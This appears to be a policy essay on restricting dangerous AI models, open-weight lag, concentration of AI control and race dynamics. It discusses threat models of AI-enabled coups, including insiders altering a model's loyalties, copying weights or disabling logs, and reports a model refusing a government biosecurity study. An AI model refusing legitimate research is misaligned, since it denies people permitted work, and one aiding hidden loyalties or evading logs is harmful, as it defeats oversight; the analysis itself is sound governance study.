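Restricting access to a dangerous model leaves fewer possible attackers but strengthens whoever keeps access. People who agree on both effects can still disagree about whether to restrict it, because one may fear terrorists more and another a coup. Whether the restriction is a good idea depends largely on how long it lasts.

### How much forecasters expect restrictions to help

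The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to suppose that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median forecast of the annual risk of an epidemic was 1.25%, compared with 0.3% without that assumption. The forecast fell to 0.4% if frontier models had to be proprietary and have tamper-resistant safeguards, and major economies required synthetic DNA sellers to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would prevent about 89% of the increase.

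Only some of these measures restrict AI, and the combined forecast doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from DNA screening. The experts also assumed that every frontier model would be closed, which one careful company can't achieve alone.

Righetti's model of lone attackers produces a similar result. In the model, the annual chance of an epidemic was about 0.28% if AI helped only biologists with PhDs and 1.1% if it helped everyone. Vetting that admitted only those biologists would therefore remove almost nine-tenths of the increase from AI, and the rest would come from people the developers had approved.

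For cyberattacks, Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents to compare three ways of releasing a model that could help moderately skilled hackers create a destructive worm. In the first, the developer publishes the weights without safeguards. In the second, it keeps the model closed, trains it to refuse dangerous requests and monitors its users. In the third, it gives defenders a head start. Four large software companies and three organisations of vetted security researchers use an unrestricted version for four months while the public uses a safeguarded one, and then the developer publishes the weights.

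The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either alternative would lower the risk of a worm that does more than $10 billion of damage. But participants disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. Many thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and some worried that a sophisticated group would steal the model and sell its services.

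Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders. Older data cited by Halstead and Righetti suggest that 90% of users had installed a fix only after 129 to 799 days, depending on the software. Even the shortest of these times is longer than four months, and defenders must find a flaw before they can fix it. However, after attackers exploited serious flaws in Microsoft Exchange in 2021, more than 92% of servers had the fix within 23 days. Four months may therefore be long enough for flaws that everyone treats as an emergency, but too short for the rest.

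### The exposure multiplier

Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm that AI would add under public access by their access multipliers. The table shows this calculation for cybercrime with a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
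| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | close to 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues, for example, start from 50,000 attempted ransomware attacks on large companies a year and assume that AI adds 10%, or 5,000 more. If 60% of the added attacks succeed and each costs the victim $4 million, public access adds $12 billion of harm a year. Open weights double this to $24 billion. Vetting multiplies the $12 billion by 0.009 for this kind of attacker, which leaves $108 million.

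All the multipliers are the researchers' assumptions. The 60% is Mythos's success rate on an undefended simulated network, so it is probably too high for real companies. The multiplier for vetted access rises from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals to 0.09 for states, which seems reasonable because states can pose as legitimate customers. But the multiplier for safety filters falls from 0.60 to 0.45 over the same range, which assumes that filters hinder states more than low-skilled criminals. Halstead and Righetti's respondents expected the opposite. Filters might hinder states more because a request for help attacking a power grid looks less innocent than a request for a fraudulent email.

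Anterola and colleagues conclude that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm, and this holds across all the baselines they consider. Their conclusion about vetting is less robust, and would fail if the true multipliers were just over three times as high as they assume. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, vetting would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure from public access. They present this figure as a target for auditors and don't claim that any existing scheme meets it.

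### How long a restriction lasts

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag by finding when a closed model first reached the score an open-weight model has now. The most recent figures are from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which found that on 3 December Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

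Open-weight models seem to be somewhat further behind in hacking. AISI estimated in July that the gap was 4 to 7 months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. Restricting access to a newly released model might therefore be effective for three to seven months, until open-weight models catch up.

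These past lags don't show when open-weight models will match today's best closed model, and catching up might take longer after a sudden advance. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its US counterpart, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. The lags also start at release, so they leave out any time the developer spends using a model internally beforehand. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival catches up three months after release, the developer has had a six-month lead. But if somebody steals the weights, the restriction can end immediately.

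An open-weight model may be much less cautious than a closed model of equal ability. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports a test of 52 models from 10 major developers. The most cautious model refused almost all dangerous biological questions, but no open-weight model refused even half of them.

One country can't do much alone to restrict access to open-weight models. Moonshot AI and Z.ai are Chinese companies, so a US ban on open weights would not stop them from publishing theirs. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

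### Whether biological tools stay restricted

Chatbots can refuse a dangerous request, but specialised biological models can't detect a user's intent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore proposes relying mainly on controls outside the models, such as screening people who want to use them.

Those controls work only if people can't easily rebuild a tool that its developer withholds. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, gave AI coding agents a description of a published tool, suitable training data and 12 hours of computing. The agents matched selected functions of two of the three tools, for tens of dollars per attempt, but none clearly rebuilt the most complex one.

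The agents may have remembered some details from training, since two of the tools are public. They also received data that an outsider might struggle to collect, and matching one function is much easier than reproducing a whole tool. Still, agents that saw only a short summary often did about as well as those that saw the full paper. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code doesn't guarantee control over what a tool can do, and suggest that controlling access to data deserves more study.

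Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that this made models worse at the targeted tasks and largely preserved their other abilities, but that the protection was not durable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* still includes data filtering and refusals in a layered defence, but describes other measures as more robust against powerful coding agents.

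### What honest users lose

The exposure multiplier leaves out the benefits of access because Anterola and colleagues assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. If defenders used AI to prevent half of the added harm from less skilled criminals, the estimated total harm under public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion.

A restriction can also keep defenders out. Suppose public access to a model would enable criminals to do $10 billion of additional damage a year and help defenders prevent $12 billion, for a net benefit of $2 billion. If vetting users cut the criminals' damage to $1 billion, the restriction would do more harm than good only if defenders then prevented less than $3 billion, a quarter of what they would have prevented with public access.

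Safeguards can obstruct even people who work on safety. Muthupandiyan and colleagues wanted to include Claude Fable 5 in their study, but it refused the task. If a government institute can't get a model to help with biosecurity research, a small medical laboratory might have the same problem and less influence with the developer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* proposes giving qualified defenders special access, which would reduce the problem for them.

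Open weights have advantages that vetted access can't provide. AISI notes that users can run such models privately and adapt them, that no provider can change or withdraw them, and that some safety research requires the weights. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without an internet connection. That model isn't dangerous, and a rule that covered only the most capable models wouldn't apply to it. Such a rule would do more harm to researchers who need the most capable models and can't afford or obtain closed ones.

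Biologists who build AI tools usually publish their methods so others can check and improve them. Science would lose some of that benefit if they kept their methods secret, and *ReproBAIT* suggests that the gain in security might be small.

### The staged release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Halstead and Righetti report that the company at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations, through Project Glasswing. It later released Fable, a version with strong safeguards, to the public.

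This head start included far more defenders than the seven organisations in the survey, and Anthropic followed it with a safeguarded model instead of open weights. The benefits could reach people outside the programme, because a fix to a widely used browser protects everyone who installs it. A hospital with its own unusual software would gain less, unless someone in the programme examined that software.

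Giving more defenders access makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use the model, the chance of at least one leak would be 0.7% with seven organisations and 14% with 150. People who fear concentrated control would still prefer the larger group, because its members can check one another and Anthropic has less power to decide who can defend themselves.

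Open-weight models limit how long such a programme can protect anyone. AISI puts them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. If that lag holds for such a large advance, they would match Mythos between August and November 2026.

The case also shows that people who depend on a company for access to a model can lose that access. In June, Anthropic suspended Fable for all users after a US export-control directive. The suspension seems to have been short, since Mozilla listed Fable 5 in a price comparison in August. But users had no say in it, and someone with an open-weight model could have kept working.

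### If the lag is three months, or three years

Suppose better defences against an epidemic will be ready in three years. Until then, the annual risk is 0.4% while a restriction holds and 1.25% once it fails, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. A longer restriction lowers the risk but also gives insiders a larger advantage. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If open-weight models are L months behind, the best closed model can complete tasks 2^(L/5.5) times as long.

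| How long the restriction lasts | Chance of an epidemic within three years | Length of tasks for closed models, compared with open-weight ones |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 3.7% | the same |
| 3 months | 3.5% | 1.5 times as long |
| 6 months | 3.3% | 2.1 times as long |
| 3 years | 1.2% | about 90 times as long |

The table probably overstates what a long restriction achieves, because DNA screening would continue to work after open-weight models caught up.

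If the lag is three months, a restriction gives a brief head start, and people who fear wide access should put most of their effort into DNA screening, vaccines, faster software fixes and agreements with the companies that publish open weights. If the lag is three years, strict vetting could prevent most of the added risk and would be worth a considerable loss of convenience and research.

People who fear concentrated control can accept a three-month restriction more easily than a three-year one, especially if many independent defenders have access. The longer restriction should worry them a great deal, because a company or government would have systems that nobody outside could match. In that case, they should insist on the kind of shared access Forethought recommends.

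If open-weight models are only three months behind the leading companies' models, a year's pause by those companies would do little to slow the race unless open-weight developers joined in. With a three-year lag, the leaders could take the extra year or two that Amodei wants and still be ahead. Similar reasoning applies for people who want to keep the lead for the sake of safety.

A three-month lag supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that restrictions achieve little, although a short head start for defenders may still be worth the modest drawbacks. If the lag were three years, that argument would fail, and they would have to show that AI adds little to the risk or that restrictions do more harm than they prevent.

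The measured lag of three to seven months is much closer to the first case. But even a short lag could give insiders a lot of power if AI progress sped up. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every month instead of every 5.5 months, closed models with a three-month lead could complete tasks eight times as long as open-weight models could, rather than 1.5 times as long.

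## How concentrated control over AI is, and how likely it is to be abused

Restricting dangerous models gives more power to the people who keep access to them. How much this matters depends on how few those people are and whether anyone could stop them. No single number measures how concentrated control is, because one group may own the computers, another may train the models, and a third may be able to overrule both.

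### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. If four companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

The index is 1 for a monopoly and 1/N for N companies of equal size, so the 0.30 here means the market is as concentrated as one split equally among about 3.3 companies. US competition authorities calculate the index from percentage shares, which turns 0.30 into 3,000, and they call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, or 0.18.

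### Chips and computing power

Control over AI is most concentrated in chip manufacturing. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms to sell, had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That share alone gives a concentration index of at least 0.53, however the other manufacturers divide the rest. The 72.5% covers contract-made chips of every kind. TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher, since it makes the ones that Nvidia, Google and AMD design.

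The companies that buy the chips are less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 25% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Meta had roughly 10%, which leaves about 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle combined. However those three divided their share, the index for companies was between about 0.12 and 0.16, below the authorities' threshold.

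But all five companies are American. If we count by country instead of by company, the index is at least 0.50. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China had only three of the 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July. A market can therefore look competitive to customers even if a government that could command all the companies in it would have no close rival.

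AI developers don't always own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers was using in December 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Millions of H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
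|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 10% |

The index for these five companies is 0.22, which would count as highly concentrated. However, they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the index is calculated for the world's entire supply, which Epoch AI puts at around 16 million H100 equivalents, the five contribute only 0.03 to it. Much of the remaining computing power runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other kinds of AI. In principle, its owners could use some of it to catch up with a leading developer that became dangerous.

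That reserve may shrink. If a group of companies has a share s of the world's computing power, and its own supply grows a-fold each year while the world's grows b-fold, its share after t years is

s × (a/b)^t

In a scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world's supply triples. Their combined share reaches about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the growth would be extremely expensive to sustain. Anthropic has kept up the pace so far, spending nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, but *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's spending is only tripling each year.

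An AI industry crash might not reverse the trend toward concentration. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant companies could absorb failing rivals, as happened with railways, unless regulators act first.

### Models and users

Concentration is harder to measure for frontier models, because capability isn't divided among developers the way sales are. One measure is the number of developers whose models are within a certain number of months of the best one, but the result depends on the cutoff. There is one controller if only the best model matters, but several if a model a few months behind is good enough, including the Chinese developers who publish their weights. The right cutoff depends on what someone could do with a lead of a few months.

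Epoch AI puts OpenAI's users at around one billion, but companies count users differently and many people use more than one assistant, so revenue is easier to compare. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue in August at over $40 billion. Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Counting only these two companies, OpenAI has 38% of the revenue and Anthropic has 62%, which gives a concentration index (the sum of squared shares) of 0.53. Including Google and others would lower the index.

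In June, Sam Altman argued that AI should be widely distributed instead of controlled by a few companies or governments, as Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports. Wide use spreads many of AI's benefits, but users have no say in how OpenAI trains its systems, and the company could withdraw access from any of them. The risk of a coup depends much less on how many people use a system than on how many can give it orders that it will put ahead of all others.

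### Who has the votes

Anthropic became a public company in November 2026 with a share structure that separates control from ownership. Its seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions. Issuing more stock cannot dilute that vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

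If the other shareholders are all small, the index for these votes is about 0.25, the same as for four equal owners. But a shareholder with 50.1% of the votes wins every time a simple majority decides, just as one with 100% would. Squaring the shares doesn't account for this.

The founders' power depends little on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, which by Lichtenberg's figures gives all seven together roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. Their special share disappears only if fewer than three of them remain in the jointly owned company for 90 days.

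However, the founders can't choose most of the directors. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven, though one of those seats needs additional approval. The founders' share decides the other three. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has places for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote. If they also choose directors by majority, someone who wanted to control both the shareholder vote and the board would have to win over seven people, a majority of four founders and a majority of three trustees, or fewer if anyone belonged to both groups.

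Seven checks is more than most rivals have, but they can be weaker in practice than on paper. The trust had the right to a majority on the board, but in early October, before the listing, one of its four seats was empty, so its directors held only three of the six occupied seats. The chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

It is also unclear how easily shareholders could remove the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. loops found no such power in the company's charter at the time and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. If removing the trust now requires a majority of the general vote, the founders could block it, but they would also be the trust's most powerful opponents if they wanted to remove it themselves.

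| Company | Who has the most votes | Main formal check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | A trust elects most of the board |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation controls the company | An agreement with state attorneys general |
| Google | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Each needs the other for a majority |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No shareholder can outvote him |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | Company law and regulators |

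Of these people, Zuckerberg has the clearest individual control, with over half of Meta's votes and less than 15% of its shares. Page and Brin together have long held a narrow majority of the votes at Google's parent company. At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, a body with a public mission controls a company that also has to satisfy investors. But a critic quoted by Fortune thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change their agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

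OpenAI has also shown that formal control can fail. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its staff. The employees used their power to protect a chief executive, but employees could also use it against one who tried to misuse the company's systems, as long as AI could not replace them.

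Shareholders and directors rarely see how a model is trained. A few engineers with permission to change the training data could pose a greater risk of secret loyalties than a shareholder with a billion dollars of stock. To measure this kind of control, auditors would have to find the smallest number of people who could together change a model's loyalties, copy its weights or turn off the logs. If one or two people are enough, a well-designed board offers little protection.

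### The companies that supply the others

The index treats companies as independent, but the leading AI companies own stakes in, supply and finance one another. Zinner reports that Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon 14.6%, in shares that carry no vote on general matters. Google also sells Anthropic computing power, lends it money and competes with it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips.

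Suppliers' contracts give them influence over Anthropic that their shares don't. The contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised money and what happens if it fails to pay rent, though Zinner notes that this does not show any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. A supplier might one day be a useful check because it could cut off a customer that was attempting a coup, but only if it found out in time. A supplier that wanted power for itself could also threaten to cut off a customer.

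Such ties make the market more concentrated than the index indicates. If companies with shares of 28% and 19% began acting together, counting them as one would raise their contribution to the index from 0.11 to 0.22, but their official market shares would not change.

### What insiders can use before the public

People outside an AI company also can't tell how far its internal models usually are ahead of the ones it sells. The gap was about three months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026, so the gap is large enough to matter.

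With a three-month internal lead on top of the open-weight lag, insiders would be six to ten months ahead of someone who relied on open weights. At Mozilla's rate of progress, the insiders' model could complete tasks about 2 to 3.5 times as long as the open-weight model could.

Insiders can also run far more copies of a model than customers can. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving customers and research, with the equivalent of roughly 870,000 H100 chips for each. The customer half served a billion people, or about one chip for every 1,150 users. If the research staff numbered a few thousand, each person would have had hundreds of chips. A company could widen this gap overnight, without training a better model, by moving capacity away from customers. Customers would notice if the service slowed down, but they wouldn't know why.

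The evaluators Amodei wants to embed in each company could track both gaps. They would need to know which models existed, who was allowed to use them, and how much computing power each group of staff had.

### What governments can demand

Governments could take control of a lab without owning any of it. In the United States, officials can restrict exports, award or withhold contracts, and investigate companies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that President Trump was considering an order that might make companies share new models with regulators before release. Early sharing would help the government find dangers, but it would also give officials access to capabilities that the public and the legislature lacked.

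Courts can limit these powers. During a dispute with Anthropic, the US Department of War gave the company a supply-chain designation, which can shut a company out of defence work. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation. An AI company can therefore resist part of the executive and win, but it's unclear what would happen in a war, when judges often defer to the government, or if a president ignored the court.

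Companies in China have much less room to refuse government demands. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and rules from 2023 require a security assessment of generative AI that could influence opinion before a company offers it to the public. The Communist Party also has branches inside large private companies, and no court is independent of it. Chinese developers all answer to the same leadership, so in estimates of political control they may be closer to one actor than to several. An index based on their market shares could still be low, because several of them compete strongly with one another.

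### What the history of coups can contribute

*Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, lists 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. That is about 7.5 attempts and 3.7 successes a year. If the world had an average of 140 countries over the period, the chance of a successful coup was about 2.7% per country per year.

This average is far too high for a stable democracy. In 2017, Andreas Beger and Michael Ward wrote in Good Authority, a political science publication, about their forecasts of the risk of a coup attempt that year in 161 countries, which placed Thailand, Burundi and Turkey well above Canada and Australia. Rich, long-established democracies have had almost no successful coups. If 20 such countries had each gone 70 years without one, that record would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of up to 0.2% per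 country per year, or about 2% over ten years.

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Most of the resulting governments did not last for generations, whereas the catastrophe that Forethought and Ord describe might be permanent. The dataset also covers only attempts by soldiers and other members of the state to remove the chief executive, so it leaves out presidents who stay in office and remove the constraints on their power.

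That second route is hard to count because it happens gradually. *A third wave of autocratization is here* (Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg, 2019) identifies 217 episodes between 1900 and 2017 in which a country became substantially less democratic, or about 1.8 a year. Some were coups, and some happened in countries that were already authoritarian. In the most recent wave, leaders mostly weakened democracies step by step while appearing to follow the law. Many of these declines stopped or reversed, so the rate is an upper limit on how often a leader permanently escapes all constraints.

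Neither dataset contains a case in which AI replaced the people a plotter needed. Each adjustment for AI is therefore a judgement.

| Adjustment | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters need fewer willing people | Attempts succeed more often | Past coups show that refusals matter, but none involved an automated army |
| Leaders of AI companies could attempt a coup | More possible plotters | No comparable cases |
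| Courts, journalists and auditors also use AI | Attempts succeed less often | Little so far |
| A new regime depends less on its people | Power lasts longer | Theoretical argument, partly based on oil states |

If the annual risk in a stable democracy is 0.05% and AI doubles it, the risk becomes 0.1%. If AI raises it fiftyfold, the risk becomes 2.5%, close to the world average for 1950 to 2010. We can estimate the starting figure from the historical record, but not how much AI would multiply it.

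### Estimates of an AI-enabled seizure of power

Another approach is to multiply the probabilities of the steps, as biological and cyber models do. The table shows this calculation for one country over ten years, using invented low and high inputs that seem defensible.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| One group gains AI that could replace most of the people a coup needs | 10% | 50% |
| Somebody in that group attempts a coup | 1% | 20% |
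| The attempt succeeds | 10% | 50% |
| **Chance of a seizure within ten years** | **0.01%** | **5%** |

The results differ by a factor of 500. The inputs to Righetti's model of bioterrorism are also uncertain, but he could check some of them against trials and past attacks. Nobody can run a trial of the second step here, which depends on the intentions of a few dozen executives and officials. An average for the general population would be a poor guide to them, particularly because people who want power are more likely to reach such positions.

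Published forecasts don't narrow the range much. Forethought argues that AI creates a "significant risk" of a coup, but readers could reasonably take "significant" to mean anything from 1% to 30%. Saeri and colleagues surveyed people about a much broader category, in which power can become centralised without anybody seizing it. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. That is about 0.005% a year, but he wrote long before modern AI and about the whole world rather than one country.

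These forecasts estimate different things, so presenting them as the two ends of one range would be misleading. None is a well-founded probability of an AI-enabled coup, because there have been no such coups to test a forecasting method on. The risk could still be large, and given this uncertainty, a decision about safeguards should depend on whether they are worth having at 0.01% as well as at 5%. Logging how executives use internal models is probably worthwhile at either probability, since it costs little. Breaking up the leading companies would be much harder to justify at 0.01%.

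### When fewer controllers are safer

Having fewer controllers of frontier AI systems could make a seizure of power either more or less likely. Suppose each controller has an independent 1% chance of attempting a seizure in a given year. If there is only one controller and its attempt would succeed half the time, the annual risk of a successful seizure is 0.5%. With five controllers, the chance of at least one attempt rises to 4.9%, so five are safer than one only if competition between them cuts the success rate of an attempt below about 10%.

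The number of controllers therefore matters less than whether they are closely matched rivals who answer to different people. If one of the five were far ahead, the other four would add little protection, and any of them might still plot to abuse its own control.

A similar calculation applies to theft. If each of five developers has a 2% annual chance of having its best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6%. A single project with the same defences would have a 2% chance, but it would also be a more valuable target than any of the five, and hostile intelligence services would concentrate on it. Merging the five would still make theft less likely if this extra attention raised the project's risk less than about fivefold, which is plausible if the project also had better security and gave fewer people access.

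Agreements are easier to keep with fewer parties. If each party independently has a 95% chance of keeping its word, two will both keep it 90% of the time, but ten will all keep it only 60% of the time. Having few chip factories also makes agreements easier to verify, because inspectors can count the chips that leave them. But this concentration means that a blockade of Taiwan or an earthquake there could stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips at once, and a state that expected to lose access might act before that happened.

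People who worry mainly about terrorists and theft have a good case for having fewer organisations control AI, provided that security improves as the number falls and that many people inside each organisation have to agree before anyone can use its systems dangerously. If one executive or president could give the orders alone, merging the projects would remove the rivals best placed to stop a coup. Concentrated chip production poses less risk of a coup than concentrated command over AI, because a chipmaker such as TSMC can refuse to supply a customer but can't give orders to that customer's AI.

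## How intense the race is, and whether it weakens safety

Several closely matched developers can keep one another from seizing power, but close rivals also have the most reason to hurry. Racing intensity is how strongly close rivals push a developer or state to move faster than it otherwise would. This pressure could make misuse more dangerous because powerful models could arrive before defences are ready, or because developers could test less and build weaker safeguards. A company can also speed up by getting better tools, so speed alone is not evidence of carelessness.

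### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances of winning by skimping on precautions.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ |
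| μ | The highest possible capability; if it is large, skill matters more than skimping |
| s | A team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

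Suppose there are two teams, neither knows how capable either of them is, and both choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es, and the team gains ε × es/μ on average. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work, which costs it ε/2. Neither team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost:

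es/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e)

If this is more than 1, both teams choose total safety. With μ = 1.5 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of a disaster is 25%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the result depends on the gap between them. Suppose team A has a capability of 1.0, team B has 0.7, and enmity is 0.5. Team A chooses a safety level of 0.6, which is the gap divided by the enmity. B could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to B. Letting A win is also worth 0.3 to B (0.6 × 0.5), so B has no reason to make that cut. The chance of a disaster is 40%. If B's capability were 0.9, A would choose a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance would be 80%.

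The table gives the chance of a disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
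| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but not when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner among five teams is rarely weak.

More information can raise the risk because it lets teams see when skimping on safety would be to their advantage. A team that doesn't know where it stands would win half the time anyway, so it has a lot to lose by being careless. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, because it would seldom win otherwise. Two teams that know they are almost equally capable have a strong reason to undercut each other on safety, since a small cut decides the race.

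AI companies can test each other's products, so they are closer to the last column than to the first. But the disaster in this model is an accident with the winner's AI. If s instead represents safeguards against misuse, the model is too optimistic in one respect, because terrorists could also use the second-best AI.

### When luck matters, or the laggard is desperate

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

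1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With m = 1, a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time, and with m = 50 it wins 99% of the time. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state has little reason to skimp on safety if this barely changes its chances.

Luck also changes the result about information. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. Below that, some states relax when they learn that they are far apart, and this benefit outweighs the harm when others learn that they are close. The commercial race between AI companies doesn't look very decisive, since OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year. A race between states for a lasting military advantage could be much more decisive.

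In another version of the model, both the winner's and the loser's precautions matter. This version fits misuse better. Each state chooses a safety level 45% lower than if only the winner's precautions mattered, because it relies partly on the other's precautions. That figure assumes that both states' precautions count equally, that enmity is 0.9 and that neither state knows its own capability or the other's.

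Emery-Xu and colleagues find some support for the model in history. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and the response to Sputnik is better evidence of haste than of carelessness.

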